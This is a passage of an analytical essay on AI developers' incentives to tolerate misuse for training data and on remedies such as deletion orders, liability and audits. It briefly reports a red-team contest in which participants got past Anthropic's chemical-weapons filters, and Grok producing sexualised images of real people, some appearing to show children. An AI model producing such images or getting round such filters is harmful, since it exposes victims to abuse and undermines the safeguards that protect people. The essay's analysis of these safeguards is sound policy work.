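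According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google does not train its AI models on new chats from users who turn off a setting called Keep Activity, unless they send feedback. It still keeps those chats for 72 hours and may use them, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. One of Google's examples is updating safety classifiers and filters, so a chat that it may not use to train Gemini might still improve a safeguard. Google can keep chats that a reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

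xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, may train on users' chats unless they change a setting, and it excludes private chats, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Grok train on your data?*. ConductAtlas quotes a clause under which xAI erases deleted conversations within 30 days unless it needs them for legal, compliance or safety purposes. A safety exception of this kind could cover flagged chats, but the clause does not say what xAI may do with the data it keeps.

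Flagged chats still have commercial value when a developer's rules allow their use only for safeguards. The developer can use them to build a better classifier, which wrongly flags fewer innocent customers. It can also use that classifier to clean the training text for its next general model, as OpenAI did with its early classifiers. But the rules prevent the developer from training its chatbot on flagged chats to make it better at ordinary tasks, which would be the most direct benefit.

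### The dispute over business customers' data

Some business customers have agreements under which a developer keeps none of their prompts or answers. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped honouring that arrangement for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. It said it needed to find patterns across many requests, and promised not to train new Claude models on the data. Anthropic also states that its staff cannot read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the company logs each time they do.

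Customers have since regained some control over their data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a plan to let businesses keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to these customers, and classifiers still check each request as it arrives.

Anthropic promised not to train on the records and then offered to leave them with the customer, which would be odd if it wanted them mainly for training. Concern for safety explains the original rule better, and a wish to keep customers may explain the exceptions. If Anthropic is right about the patterns, then by making the exceptions it has agreed to miss some of them for now.

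A developer may also collect far more data than it needs even when there is no misuse. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports a test in which the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, promised to delete all user data uploaded to the company up to that point. He evidently valued his customers' trust more than the data, although deleting the data would not remove anything that a model had already learned from it.

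### What developers pay for ordinary conversations

OpenAI offers some business customers free use of its models in exchange for their data. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible customers who share their traffic can use up to a million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on smaller ones. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Customers in the lowest usage tiers get a quarter of these allowances. OpenAI uses the shared data to measure the quality of its models and to train new ones.

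To convert this to a price per conversation, suppose a million tokens would otherwise cost $5 and a conversation uses 2,000. A million tokens then covers 500 conversations, so the customer gets one cent for each. In the economic model, the data from a risky session is worth $1.50, or 150 times as much. An unusual case of misuse may well be worth that to a safety team, but most risky sessions are routine.

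The calculation is only a rough guide to what OpenAI thinks the data is worth. Processing a token costs the company less than it charges, and the free tokens may attract customers who later pay for more. Some businesses would refuse to share their data at this price, so OpenAI might have to pay them much more for it.

Individuals usually get nothing in return for letting developers train on their data. Anthropic offers the same training choice on its free and paid consumer plans, and users do not pay more if they refuse. OpenAI also lets individuals opt out, but does not train on business customers' data unless they agree. Both companies therefore mainly distinguish individuals from businesses, rather than paying users from free ones. Refusing has a small drawback at Google, where some connected apps stop working when a user turns off Keep Activity.

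These terms fit the theory that each person's data is cheap because other people's data already contains most of the same information. They also count against the idea that developers badly need each additional ordinary conversation. If they did, they would probably charge people for opting out or reward them for staying in. The terms are much weaker evidence about the value of misuse data, since nobody offers free tokens for it.

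### Applying the three tests

Anthropic states in its policy that it "will" use flagged chats, at least for safeguards, which is stronger than the usual "may". OpenAI described in 2022 how it had built classifiers in response to real abuse. Both companies claim that this data helps, but neither account measures how much of the benefit depends on letting misuse continue.

The retention rules are weak evidence of discretion because they show only that a developer can choose how long to keep a record, not that it could have stopped the session that produced it. Private Safety Processing is more informative. If it works as OpenAI describes, the company can enforce its rules without reading or keeping the text, so it does not have to choose between enforcement and its customers' privacy. It would also lose little training data by enforcing strictly on these accounts, since it does not train on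 their data.

Nothing in these policies shows that developers tolerate risky use to get training data. A developer can block a request and still keep it and learn from it, so one that wants misuse data can also enforce its rules strictly.

OpenAI's offer of free tokens to customers who share their data makes a better test possible. Customers who accept and customers who decline use the same models under the same usage policies, but OpenAI can train only on data from those who accept. With OpenAI's permission, a tester could open two identical accounts, share data from only one, and send the same prohibited requests from both. If OpenAI refused fewer requests from the sharing account, or took longer to ban it, revenue would be an unlikely explanation, because that account would pay less for the same traffic. Equal treatment would be harder to interpret. OpenAI might have no data motive, or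 it might have set one lenient threshold for all customers because of what it learns from some of them.

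## Remedies that lower the value of the data: deletion, limits on reuse and substitutes

Developers may lose little useful data by enforcing their rules if they can learn most of what they want to know from the requests they block. Regulators can further reduce the value of data from risky use by ordering developers to destroy it and the models trained on it, or by restricting what developers may train. Developers can also get similar data elsewhere, which makes the data from risky use less valuable to them.

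In the economic model, each of these remedies lowers v, the value of the data from one tolerated session. The example firm values that data at $1.50 and blocks 5% of risky sessions. It would block 15% if it could buy equivalent data for $0.50 a session, and 20% if the data became worthless to it. Both levels are far below the 80% that would be best for society when none of the data's value is business stealing, because lowering v does not change the firm's expectation that it will pay only $3 of every $10 of harm. Such a substitute also raises the best level for society to 95%, because society can then get the data without the harm.

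### What the FTC told firms to destroy

A deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is a legal order to destroy data and sometimes the models trained on it. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first extended such an order to algorithms in 2019, in a case about Facebook data that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had collected illegally. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that an algorithm keeps what it learned from the data, so deleting only the data would leave the firm with much of the benefit.

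Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it switched on face recognition for most users, who could not turn it off, and that it kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and, within 90 days, any models it had developed from users' uploads. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called this "an important course correction" because the FTC had previously let violators keep technology built on "ill-gotten data". World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* quotes his statement.

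Everalbum had become a face-recognition company called Paravision, so it had a product to lose. But it said it had already launched a newer model that used none of the app's data. If so, the order destroyed models the company no longer needed. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the FTC promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report, which was due after a year.

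In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The app had kept children's information indefinitely unless a parent asked to have it deleted. Millar and Marshall list a $1.5 million penalty and a 30-day deadline for deleting the data. WW also had 90 days to destroy any models built from the data and confirm this under oath, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). But the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained algorithms on the data, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out, so there may have been no models to destroy.

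The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in some of its stores. The FTC required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. According to HIPAA Journal, Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images and 60 days to find and instruct the third parties. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier (VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*).

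None of these firms seems to have lost a model it still depended on. An order against a chatbot company's main model would cost far more, which could make it a better deterrent but might also make a regulator reluctant to issue it.

### Why the threat of deletion may not change much

Suppose a court orders a developer to remove 10,000 fraud transcripts from a chatbot. Training on them slightly changed a huge number of the model's weights, and millions of other conversations changed the same weights, so engineers cannot find and delete a part of the model that contains only the transcripts. The surest method is to train the model again without them. If the developer used the transcripts only in the last stage of fine-tuning, it can restart from a copy saved before that stage. If they were in the initial training data, it has to start from the beginning. Either way, it needs to know which data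 went into which model. A developer that kept poor records can neither carry out the order properly nor prove that it has.

The FTC's orders cover any model developed "in whole or in part" from the data, so no one has to work out how much each record contributed. This makes the threat severe, but the penalty doesn't depend on how much of the data the firm used. If retraining costs $1 million and the firm sees a 1% chance of an order, the expected cost is $10,000. Spread over 10,000 transcripts, that is $1 each, which would lower v from $1.50 to $0.50. But the firm faces the same expected cost if it trains on a single transcript. Each further transcript adds nothing to that cost, so the firm again gains the full $1.50 from it. The threat therefore gives the firm a good reason to keep all such data out of a model, but does little to encourage stricter enforcement once some of it is in.

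Deletion orders also come late. In the earlier example of ageing data, a firm gets about $1.14 of a session's $1.50 value within two years. A firm certain to lose the data after two years would therefore raise its blocking rate only from 5% to about 8.6%.

By then, the benefits may have spread to other models. The developer can train its next chatbot on the first one's answers, or filter that chatbot's training text with a classifier trained on the transcripts. It is unclear whether "in part" would cover the second chatbot. A firm may also have sold or licensed its models, as Character.AI did two years before its bankruptcy.

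Deletion also faces a legal obstacle, because the FTC's cases concerned data that firms had allegedly obtained or kept unlawfully. A chatbot company's terms usually allow it to store a fraudster's messages and train on them, so it holds them lawfully even if it was lax about the fraud. Deletion would affect how firms enforce their own rules only if the law required them to forfeit data from sessions they knowingly tolerated.

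Recent federal policy may weaken the threat of deletion orders. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to review earlier actions on AI and suspend or rescind those that conflicted with his policy (DiResta (2026), *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). That December, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool (Bensur, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*). According to Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, the commissioners want to rule out cases that rest mainly on speculation about how customers might misuse a product. The Rytr case did not involve a deletion order, but a developer that expects fewer federal cases about its customers' misuse has less reason to fear such an order.

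### Rules on what the data may train

Children's data is the main exception, because a US firm can break the law just by collecting it without a parent's consent. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children under 13. The FTC amended its rule under the act in 2025, and firms had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

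Under the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), a firm needs a parent's separate consent before it gives a child's personal information to another company for training AI, because the FTC does not consider such training integral to a website or online service. A chatbot company that trains its own model on the information needs only the ordinary parental consent to collect and use it. The new requirement therefore reduces what the company could earn from selling the data more than what it gains from using the data itself.

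The amended rule also forbids firms to keep a child's information indefinitely. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2025) that firms had cited machine learning to justify keeping it, and that this did not override the law. The firms' justification is direct evidence that some of them value children's data for training, though it concerns keeping data rather than tolerating risky use.

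Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule Changes Include AI Training Consent Requirement* (2025) puts the maximum fine at $53,088 per violation. If one record counted as one violation, a chance of about 1 in 35,000 of that fine would offset $1.50 of data value. The real chance may be low, since the article describes routine audits as unlikely and notes that, after security incidents, regulators have fined companies for keeping too much data. The FTC also did not explain what a company must do when a parent withdraws consent for data already in a model. A general-audience service must follow the rule once it knows a user is a child, which gives it a reason to avoid finding out users' ages.

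For adults, a rule could let developers use flagged conversations to train safeguards but not general models, as some developers already promise. Suppose $0.30 of the data's $1.50 value (v) comes from better safeguards and the rest from a better chatbot. The rule would then lower v to $0.30, and the firm would block 17% of risky sessions.

Safeguards are hard to define. The fraud classifier clearly qualifies, but a chatbot's refusals are part of the chatbot, so an engineer who fine-tunes it on corrected transcripts is building a safeguard by training a general model. A workable rule might allow training on the corrected examples but not on the original transcripts. It would also have to specify whether a developer may use the classifier to clean training text for its next chatbot.

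### What Moonshot gave up

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was about to publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training while trying to preserve general coding skills.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the model's general training text and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained with the security data succeeded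 on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the version trained without it.

The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%. K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 without the data that seemed most relevant, presumably because ordinary programming teaches many of the same skills. It also remained competitive at ordinary work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

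Moonshot's comparison of model versions with and without a kind of data is close to the experiment that would measure v. The data was not a collection of customers' misuse records, so the result only suggests that a developer might lose little from a limit on reusing such records when plenty of related data remains. For the same reason, the limit might do little to make the model less dangerous. Moonshot was at a competitive disadvantage in this one skill, though, because DeepSeek's rival V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

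### Buying, inventing and sharing the data

A substitute lowers v only if it costs less than the data it replaces is worth to the firm. Suppose a professional red teamer earns $60 an hour and can produce 30 realistic attempts at fraud in that time. Each attempt costs $2, so a firm that values the data from a tolerated session at $1.50 would not pay for the substitute. It might still pay for attempts at rare and dangerous misuse, where one example is worth much more. Red teamers can also let the model comply without hurting anyone, since nobody receives the fake bank messages it writes. They are less useful for companion chatbots, because they cannot reproduce months of real conversation in an afternoon of acting.

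Bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find a weakness, can be cheaper. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past new filters on its Claude chatbot and obtain answers to eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages in about 3,700 hours. Four of them completed all eight levels, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. That is about 18 cents a message, or 55 cents for a session of three messages, close to the $0.50 in the example. This figure excludes Anthropic's own costs, and it was low partly because nearly all the participants were paid nothing.

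Anthropic chose the questions, so the contest could show how people get past a filter but not what they would want from the chatbot. The unexpected misuse OpenAI found with GPT-3 suggests this gap is serious.

More outsiders might test models for free if they did not risk losing their accounts, a danger Klyman described. A developer could promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and report what they find. The promise would be easy to make, but fraudsters could abuse it by posing as testers, just as the user in the hypothetical case invented a staff training course. Registering testers in advance would help, though it would exclude people who find a weakness by accident.

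A developer can also have language models write the examples. Anthropic trained the filters in its contest on such synthetic data, generated from a list of what to allow and what to forbid. In its own test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters raised computing costs by almost a quarter and made the chatbot slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Synthetic data works for a well-defined danger, but language models also wrote the test attacks, and the contest's winners still got past the filters.

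Finally, firms can pool the examples they already have. If ten developers each find 100 examples of a new fraud, sharing gives each of them 1,000 without anyone tolerating more. OpenAI's work with the US clearing house on child abuse images shows that cooperation can work. Firms can share digital fingerprints of such images without sharing the images themselves, but a useful fraud transcript may reveal a good deal about its writer and the intended victim. A firm may also hold back data that makes its product safer than its rivals'. Economists usually worry that members of a pool will rely on the others and contribute too little. That reliance has an advantage here, because a firm that can learn from its rivals' cases has less reason to let misuse continue on its own service.

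### When losing the data makes people less safe

Misuse data helps to build safeguards, so destroying it can hurt the people the remedy is meant to protect. The worked example shows how large this effect could be. It again assumes that $0.30 of the firm's $1.50 comes from safeguards and $1.20 from a better chatbot, and that the $0.50 benefit to others also comes from safeguards. The table compares each remedy with doing nothing, and its last two columns give the monthly gain or loss to society.

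| Remedy | Firm blocks | If the $1.20 is a real benefit | If the $1.20 is business stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute at $0.50 a session | 15% | +$925 | +$865 |
| Use for safeguards only | 17% | −$170 | +$970 |
| No use at all | 20% | −$590 | +$550 |

A complete ban on using the data leads to the most blocking, but it can leave society worse off. The firm blocks 150 more sessions a month, which is worth about $1,010. But it still tolerates 800 sessions, and society loses the $2 benefit from each one's data, or $1,600 in all. An exception for safeguards reduces that loss by $420. With the exception, the limit benefits society if more than about 15% of the $1.20 is business stealing. The substitute does well in both cases because the firm can keep using all its data.

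A court could write the same exception into a deletion order. The firm would destroy a chatbot trained on the data but keep a restricted copy of the records for classifiers and tests. The FTC's orders against Everalbum and WW covered "any models or algorithms" developed from the data, which would include a classifier that protects users. The exception is easier to defend for a fraudster's messages than for a child's account of wanting to die. The child's family may reasonably want the company to erase that account even if it could help protect someone else.

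## Remedies that raise the cost of weak enforcement: liability, fines and outside checks

Even under a complete ban on using misuse data, the example firm would block only 20% of risky sessions, because it would still expect to pay only $3 of every $10 of harm. Liability and fines can raise that $3 (p in the economic model), which depends on how much the firm would have to pay and how likely it is to have to pay. A court can raise the amount by awarding higher damages, while auditors and whistleblowers can raise the likelihood by making weak enforcement harder to hide.

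### Making the firm pay for all the harm

Under full liability, p rises from $3 to $10. After counting $1 of revenue and $1.50 of data, the firm loses $7.50 on each risky session it tolerates, so it blocks 75% of risky sessions instead of 5%. If a deletion order also made the data worthless, the firm would block 90%.

The best level for society is 80% when none of the data's value is business stealing. Full liability alone achieves only 75%, mainly because the firm still earns $1 from each session. Adding deletion pushes the level above 80% and destroys useful data from the sessions that get through. The table shows society's monthly gain from each policy compared with doing nothing.

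| Policy | Firm blocks | Data is useful | Data's value to the firm is all business stealing | Data is useful, but blocking costs society twice what it costs the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 75% | +$2,800 | +$3,850 | $0 |
| Full liability and deletion | 90% | +$2,560 | +$3,990 | −$1,475 |

The last column accounts for the losses of people whom the firm wrongly blocks. Full liability then brings no gain, because the harm to innocent users cancels the benefit of stopping more fraud. A payment of $6.50 would lead the firm to block 40%, the best level in that case, and society would gain about $1,225 a month.

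These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires the example firm to block 80%. The firm would comply if it expected to pay more than about $5.70 per tolerated session for falling short, so damages would not have to cover all the harm. But Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, point out that the right standard of care can be hard to define and that the victim has to prove the firm fell below it. Someone who receives a fake bank message cannot know what share of frauds the developer blocks.

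### When a platform should pay less than the full harm

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) study a platform that charges businesses for access to its users, as Facebook charges advertisers. Some of the businesses are harmful, and the platform can keep them out by raising its price or paying for audits that detect them. Suing harmful businesses would be enough if they could pay for all the damage they do, but fraudsters often have no money or cannot be found. A platform with no liability then does no auditing, because it would lose the fees that fraudsters pay.

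Suppose that reaching a user is worth $4 to a safe business and $6 to a fraudster, who causes $10 of harm on average. The platform charges $4, the most that safe businesses will pay. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $6 on each contact between a fraudster and a user. Society loses only $4 in Hua and Spier's accounting, because the fraudster's $6 gain offsets part of the victim's loss. The platform would therefore audit too much. If it paid $8 instead, its loss would match society's $4 and it would audit the right amount.

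That conclusion depends on counting the fraudster's gain as a benefit to society. If the gain does not count, society loses the full $10, and even full liability is too weak because the platform still collects its $4 fee. The case for partial liability is stronger when the harmful businesses also produce something of value.

Pricing works better against fraudsters who can pay some damages themselves. If a fraudster expected to pay $3 in damages, a contact would be worth only $3 to him, and a price of $4 would keep him out. But if more than a quarter of the businesses were fraudsters, the platform would earn more by cutting its price to $3 and admitting everyone. Holding the platform liable can make that price cut unprofitable. Hua and Spier also note that a platform able to charge detected offenders more, as Meta did with suspected scammers, has more reason to keep them, so its liability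 needs to be higher.

Liability is less necessary when users can protect themselves. On a shopping site, buyers who see that a platform checks its sellers poorly will pay less, so the platform has a financial reason to check them. That incentive fails if buyers cannot observe the checks or underestimate the danger, as children may, or if the product hurts someone else. By this reasoning, a developer should be liable for fraud against people who never used its chatbot, and for dangerous chats with teenagers. The argument for liability is weakest when an adult knowingly takes a risk that affects nobody else.

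### Wrongful blocking and the demand for data

Lefouili and Madio warn that a platform facing liability may remove lawful material in a "grey area", especially if nobody is likely to sue it for removing too much. In Hua and Spier's model, by contrast, the possibility of mistakes is a reason to keep liability the same or increase it, because a platform that wrongly removes a safe business loses the fee that business pays and so becomes reluctant to audit.

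The two arguments suit different companies. Hua and Spier's platform charges safe businesses everything that access is worth to them, so it bears the loss when it removes one. A chatbot company that bans an innocent free user loses very little, while the user may lose months of work. The company would therefore need another reason to be careful, such as having to hear appeals or compensate users for wrongful bans.

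Liability may also increase the value of misuse data. Lefouili and Madio observe that established platforms can use their past data to train better detection systems, which lowers their liability costs and gives them an advantage over new firms. They add that a platform might respond to stricter liability by asking users for identity documents or collecting more data about them.

In the worked example, suppose again that $0.30 of the data's $1.50 value comes from better safeguards. If p rises from $3 to $10 and the safeguard value rises in proportion, to $1, then v becomes $2.20. The firm would then block 68%, instead of the 75% it would block if v stayed at $1.50. Liability still helps a lot, but the firm gains more than before from any record it can get only by tolerating a session. A developer that learns nearly as much from blocked requests would not have this problem.

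*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how penalties affect the demand for safety data. In the paper's model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The firms pay when the chatbot causes an accident, for example by giving bad legal advice. Both the supplier and the firms can collect data to make the language model safer.

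The cost of accidents is b/n^β, where b reflects the size of the penalty, n is the amount of safety data and β describes how quickly more data helps. A firm that does its own safety training collects data in proportion to

b^(1/(1 + β)).

If β is 1, quadrupling the penalty doubles the data and halves the accidents. The firm still pays twice as much in penalties, so its profits fall.

Competition generally makes the travel agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because its work makes every agency's chatbot safer but its fees capture only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds that fines and minimum standards increase investment, though very strict rules could drive the supplier out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes companies pay to collect or generate safety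 data, so it does not predict that higher fines would make them tolerate more misuse.

Liability could also fall on a company that buys data. Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, simulated China's data market by dividing the mainland economy into 14,526 cells and placing buyers and sellers in them. They tested different ways of splitting the cost of harm between buyer and seller. Total welfare was highest when the buyer bore the full risk of what it did with the data, and trade also rose. The buyer controls the data after the sale, so it can usually prevent misuse more cheaply than the seller.

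This kind of rule would have mattered in the Character.AI auction, where the opening bidder's contract did not limit how it could use or resell the chats. But Zhang and Zhu used language models to estimate the preferences of companies they could not survey, so their simulation is better evidence of how such a rule might work than of how large its effect would be.

### Harms too large for a developer to pay

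Some AI harms could exceed everything the developer owns. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer deciding whether to release an algorithm with uncertain effects on other people. The paper starts with a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs, which works like full liability. This tax leads to the right decision if the developer can always pay and agrees with society about the risks.

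But suppose a product will earn $1 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm to others. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the product is not worth releasing. If the developer can pay no more than the $1 billion it earns, and pays only when the disaster happens, its expected payment is $10 million, so it will release the product.

A regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance. The charge would be $2 billion, or all of the developer's revenue if the law capped it there, and either amount would leave no profit. Charging in advance works in theory even when the developer has limited money. In practice, developers would have to pay very large sums for disasters that usually did not happen, and they would dispute the regulator's estimate of the odds.

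A later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), is mainly about that disagreement. In it, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% expects to pay $200 million even under unlimited liability, so it goes ahead. A regulator could adjust a tax on expected harm to correct for this optimism, but it would need to know what the developer really believed, and every developer would have a reason to claim to be a pessimist if pessimists paid less tax.

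Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend controlling the number of users directly. A regulator would first decide whether to allow a full release or require a test on a limited group. After seeing the results, it would approve or withdraw the product.

They also derive the best size for the test. If κ is the number of users that guarantees an informative result, the regulator should test on this share of κ, up to 100%:

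(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)).

N is the population, and α describes how the chance of learning something grows with the size of the test. Λ is the value of the information relative to the cost of exposing one more person to the product. With a population of 100 million, κ of 1 million, α of 0.5 and Λ of 0.01, the best test has 250,000 users. A developer that cares less about harm to others and is more optimistic might put Λ at 0.02, and would then choose a test with a million users.

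A test before release has to measure more than whether users like the product. OpenAI tried its April 2025 update on a small group of users and mostly learned that they liked it. Such a test also cannot show how strictly a company will enforce its rules a year later, so a regulator would have to repeat the test or make approval depend on the rate of abuse after release.

### What Tesla and TikTok agreed or were told to pay

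In April 2019 George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. As he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the victims separately. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer, and in August 2025 a jury ordered it to pay about four times as much.

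The award was $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek (2026)). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Carrier Management (2026)). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July the Chamber led business organisations in asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict. They argued that it would impose a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

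A jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Model S crash, and the award against the company came to $243 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. That limit would reduce the total to about $172 million.

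Such a verdict adds much less to p than its size suggests. If one in every 100 million trips with an inattentive driver led to a $243 million award, Tesla would expect to pay $2.43 per trip. If it could settle each case for $60 million, it would expect to pay 60 cents. The award is about a week's revenue from 10 million driver-assistance subscriptions, a target in Elon Musk's pay package.

The verdict does not seem to have persuaded Tesla to monitor drivers more strictly, since three months later Musk was talking of letting them text. But it may have made Tesla more willing to settle. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a suit over a fatal collision with a fire engine shortly before the jury trial, and that it has settled other cases faster since the Florida verdict. The terms are confidential. Settlements compensate victims and raise p, but they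 also spare engineers from explaining in open court why the company chose a particular safeguard.

TikTok agreed in 2026 to pay $400 million to end a case in which the US Justice Department claimed that it had illegally collected personal information from children under 13. Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* describes the payment as one of the largest ever under the federal children's privacy law.

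The $400 million TikTok paid equals the maximum fine for only about 7,500 violations. That is $40 per child if the case concerned 10 million children, or $400 if it concerned one million. Either figure could exceed what a platform earns from one child's data. But the company paid years after it collected the data, and only because the government brought a case. A firm that expected a 5% chance of paying $40 per child would count that as an expected cost of $2.

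Unlike the Tesla verdict, this penalty is for collecting data, so it discourages companies from gathering children's data even when nobody can prove that the data led to an injury. It does not show that TikTok tolerated dangerous behaviour to get the data.

### Grok's sexualised images

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly as replies. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk, who owned both xAI and X, accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship.

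On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but anyone could still use the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office complained that the change had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

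California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January. The same day, X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such images where they were illegal. Two days later, Bonta ordered xAI to stop producing the images. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. It still made sexualised pictures, even when they told it that the people shown had not agreed.

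X made its main change before any of these investigations had reached a finding, so it was not reacting to a fine already imposed. It may have feared future fines, further blocks or the loss of advertisers, but the events came too close together to separate the effects of these pressures. The Commission opened its formal investigation after the January limits, so that investigation cannot explain them, but the Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok.

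X and Meta both enforced more where weak enforcement had become expensive. X's promise to block images where they were illegal is the best clue, because it tied the safeguard to local law even though the company evidently could have blocked them everywhere. Meta made a similar choice when it verified advertisers in Taiwan while its algorithms showed the blocked ads elsewhere.

There is little evidence that xAI tolerated the images to collect data. Its first restriction excluded free users, which would have lost it many records of what people asked for. That restriction fits better with a wish to keep paying customers. A more respectable possible reason is that paying users are easier to identify if they break the law. The images were Grok's own output, and xAI could have generated similar ones without publishing them.

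### Publishing rates of abuse

A regulator that wants to raise p has to find out how much risky use a company tolerates. The simplest check is to require the company to publish how much abuse it finds and how it responds. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to report on their moderation, including the error rates of automated tools.

A company can publish good figures without enforcing more. In the earlier example, a million conversations included 1,000 frauds, and the classifier missed 400 of them at its higher threshold. The company could truthfully report that it had acted on every fraud it confirmed. Its published fraud rate would be 0.06% instead of 0.1%, and it could lower the rate further by raising the threshold again. It could also count a warning as an action, or move borderline cases into a category it doesn't publish.

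Outside reviewers could avoid this by reading a random sample of all conversations, including those the classifier did not flag. But they would have to read about 250,000 conversations to find 100 of the missed frauds, so they too would need to sample high-scoring conversations more heavily and correct for that in their estimate. Users would also need privacy protections, because strangers would be reading their chats.

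### Audits of enforcement thresholds

An auditor could check how certain a company must be before it bans someone. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year, though it does not set a threshold for certainty. An audit of Meta's rule for banning advertisers would have found the 95% certainty requirement years before Reuters reported it.

A company can easily comply with a fixed threshold while acting less often. Suppose a regulator requires action whenever a classifier puts the chance of fraud at 80% or higher. The company could retrain its classifier to give lower scores, so that a conversation that once scored 85% now scores 75% and no longer requires action. It could also cap the number of cases that reviewers may close each day, much as Meta capped how much revenue one of its teams could cost the company.

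Auditors should therefore test the whole system. They could send it a secret set of known fraudulent and innocent requests, replace the set regularly, and record how many of the accounts that sent the requests still worked a week later. A company might recognise the test accounts and treat them more strictly, so the auditors would have to make them look like ordinary customers' accounts.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

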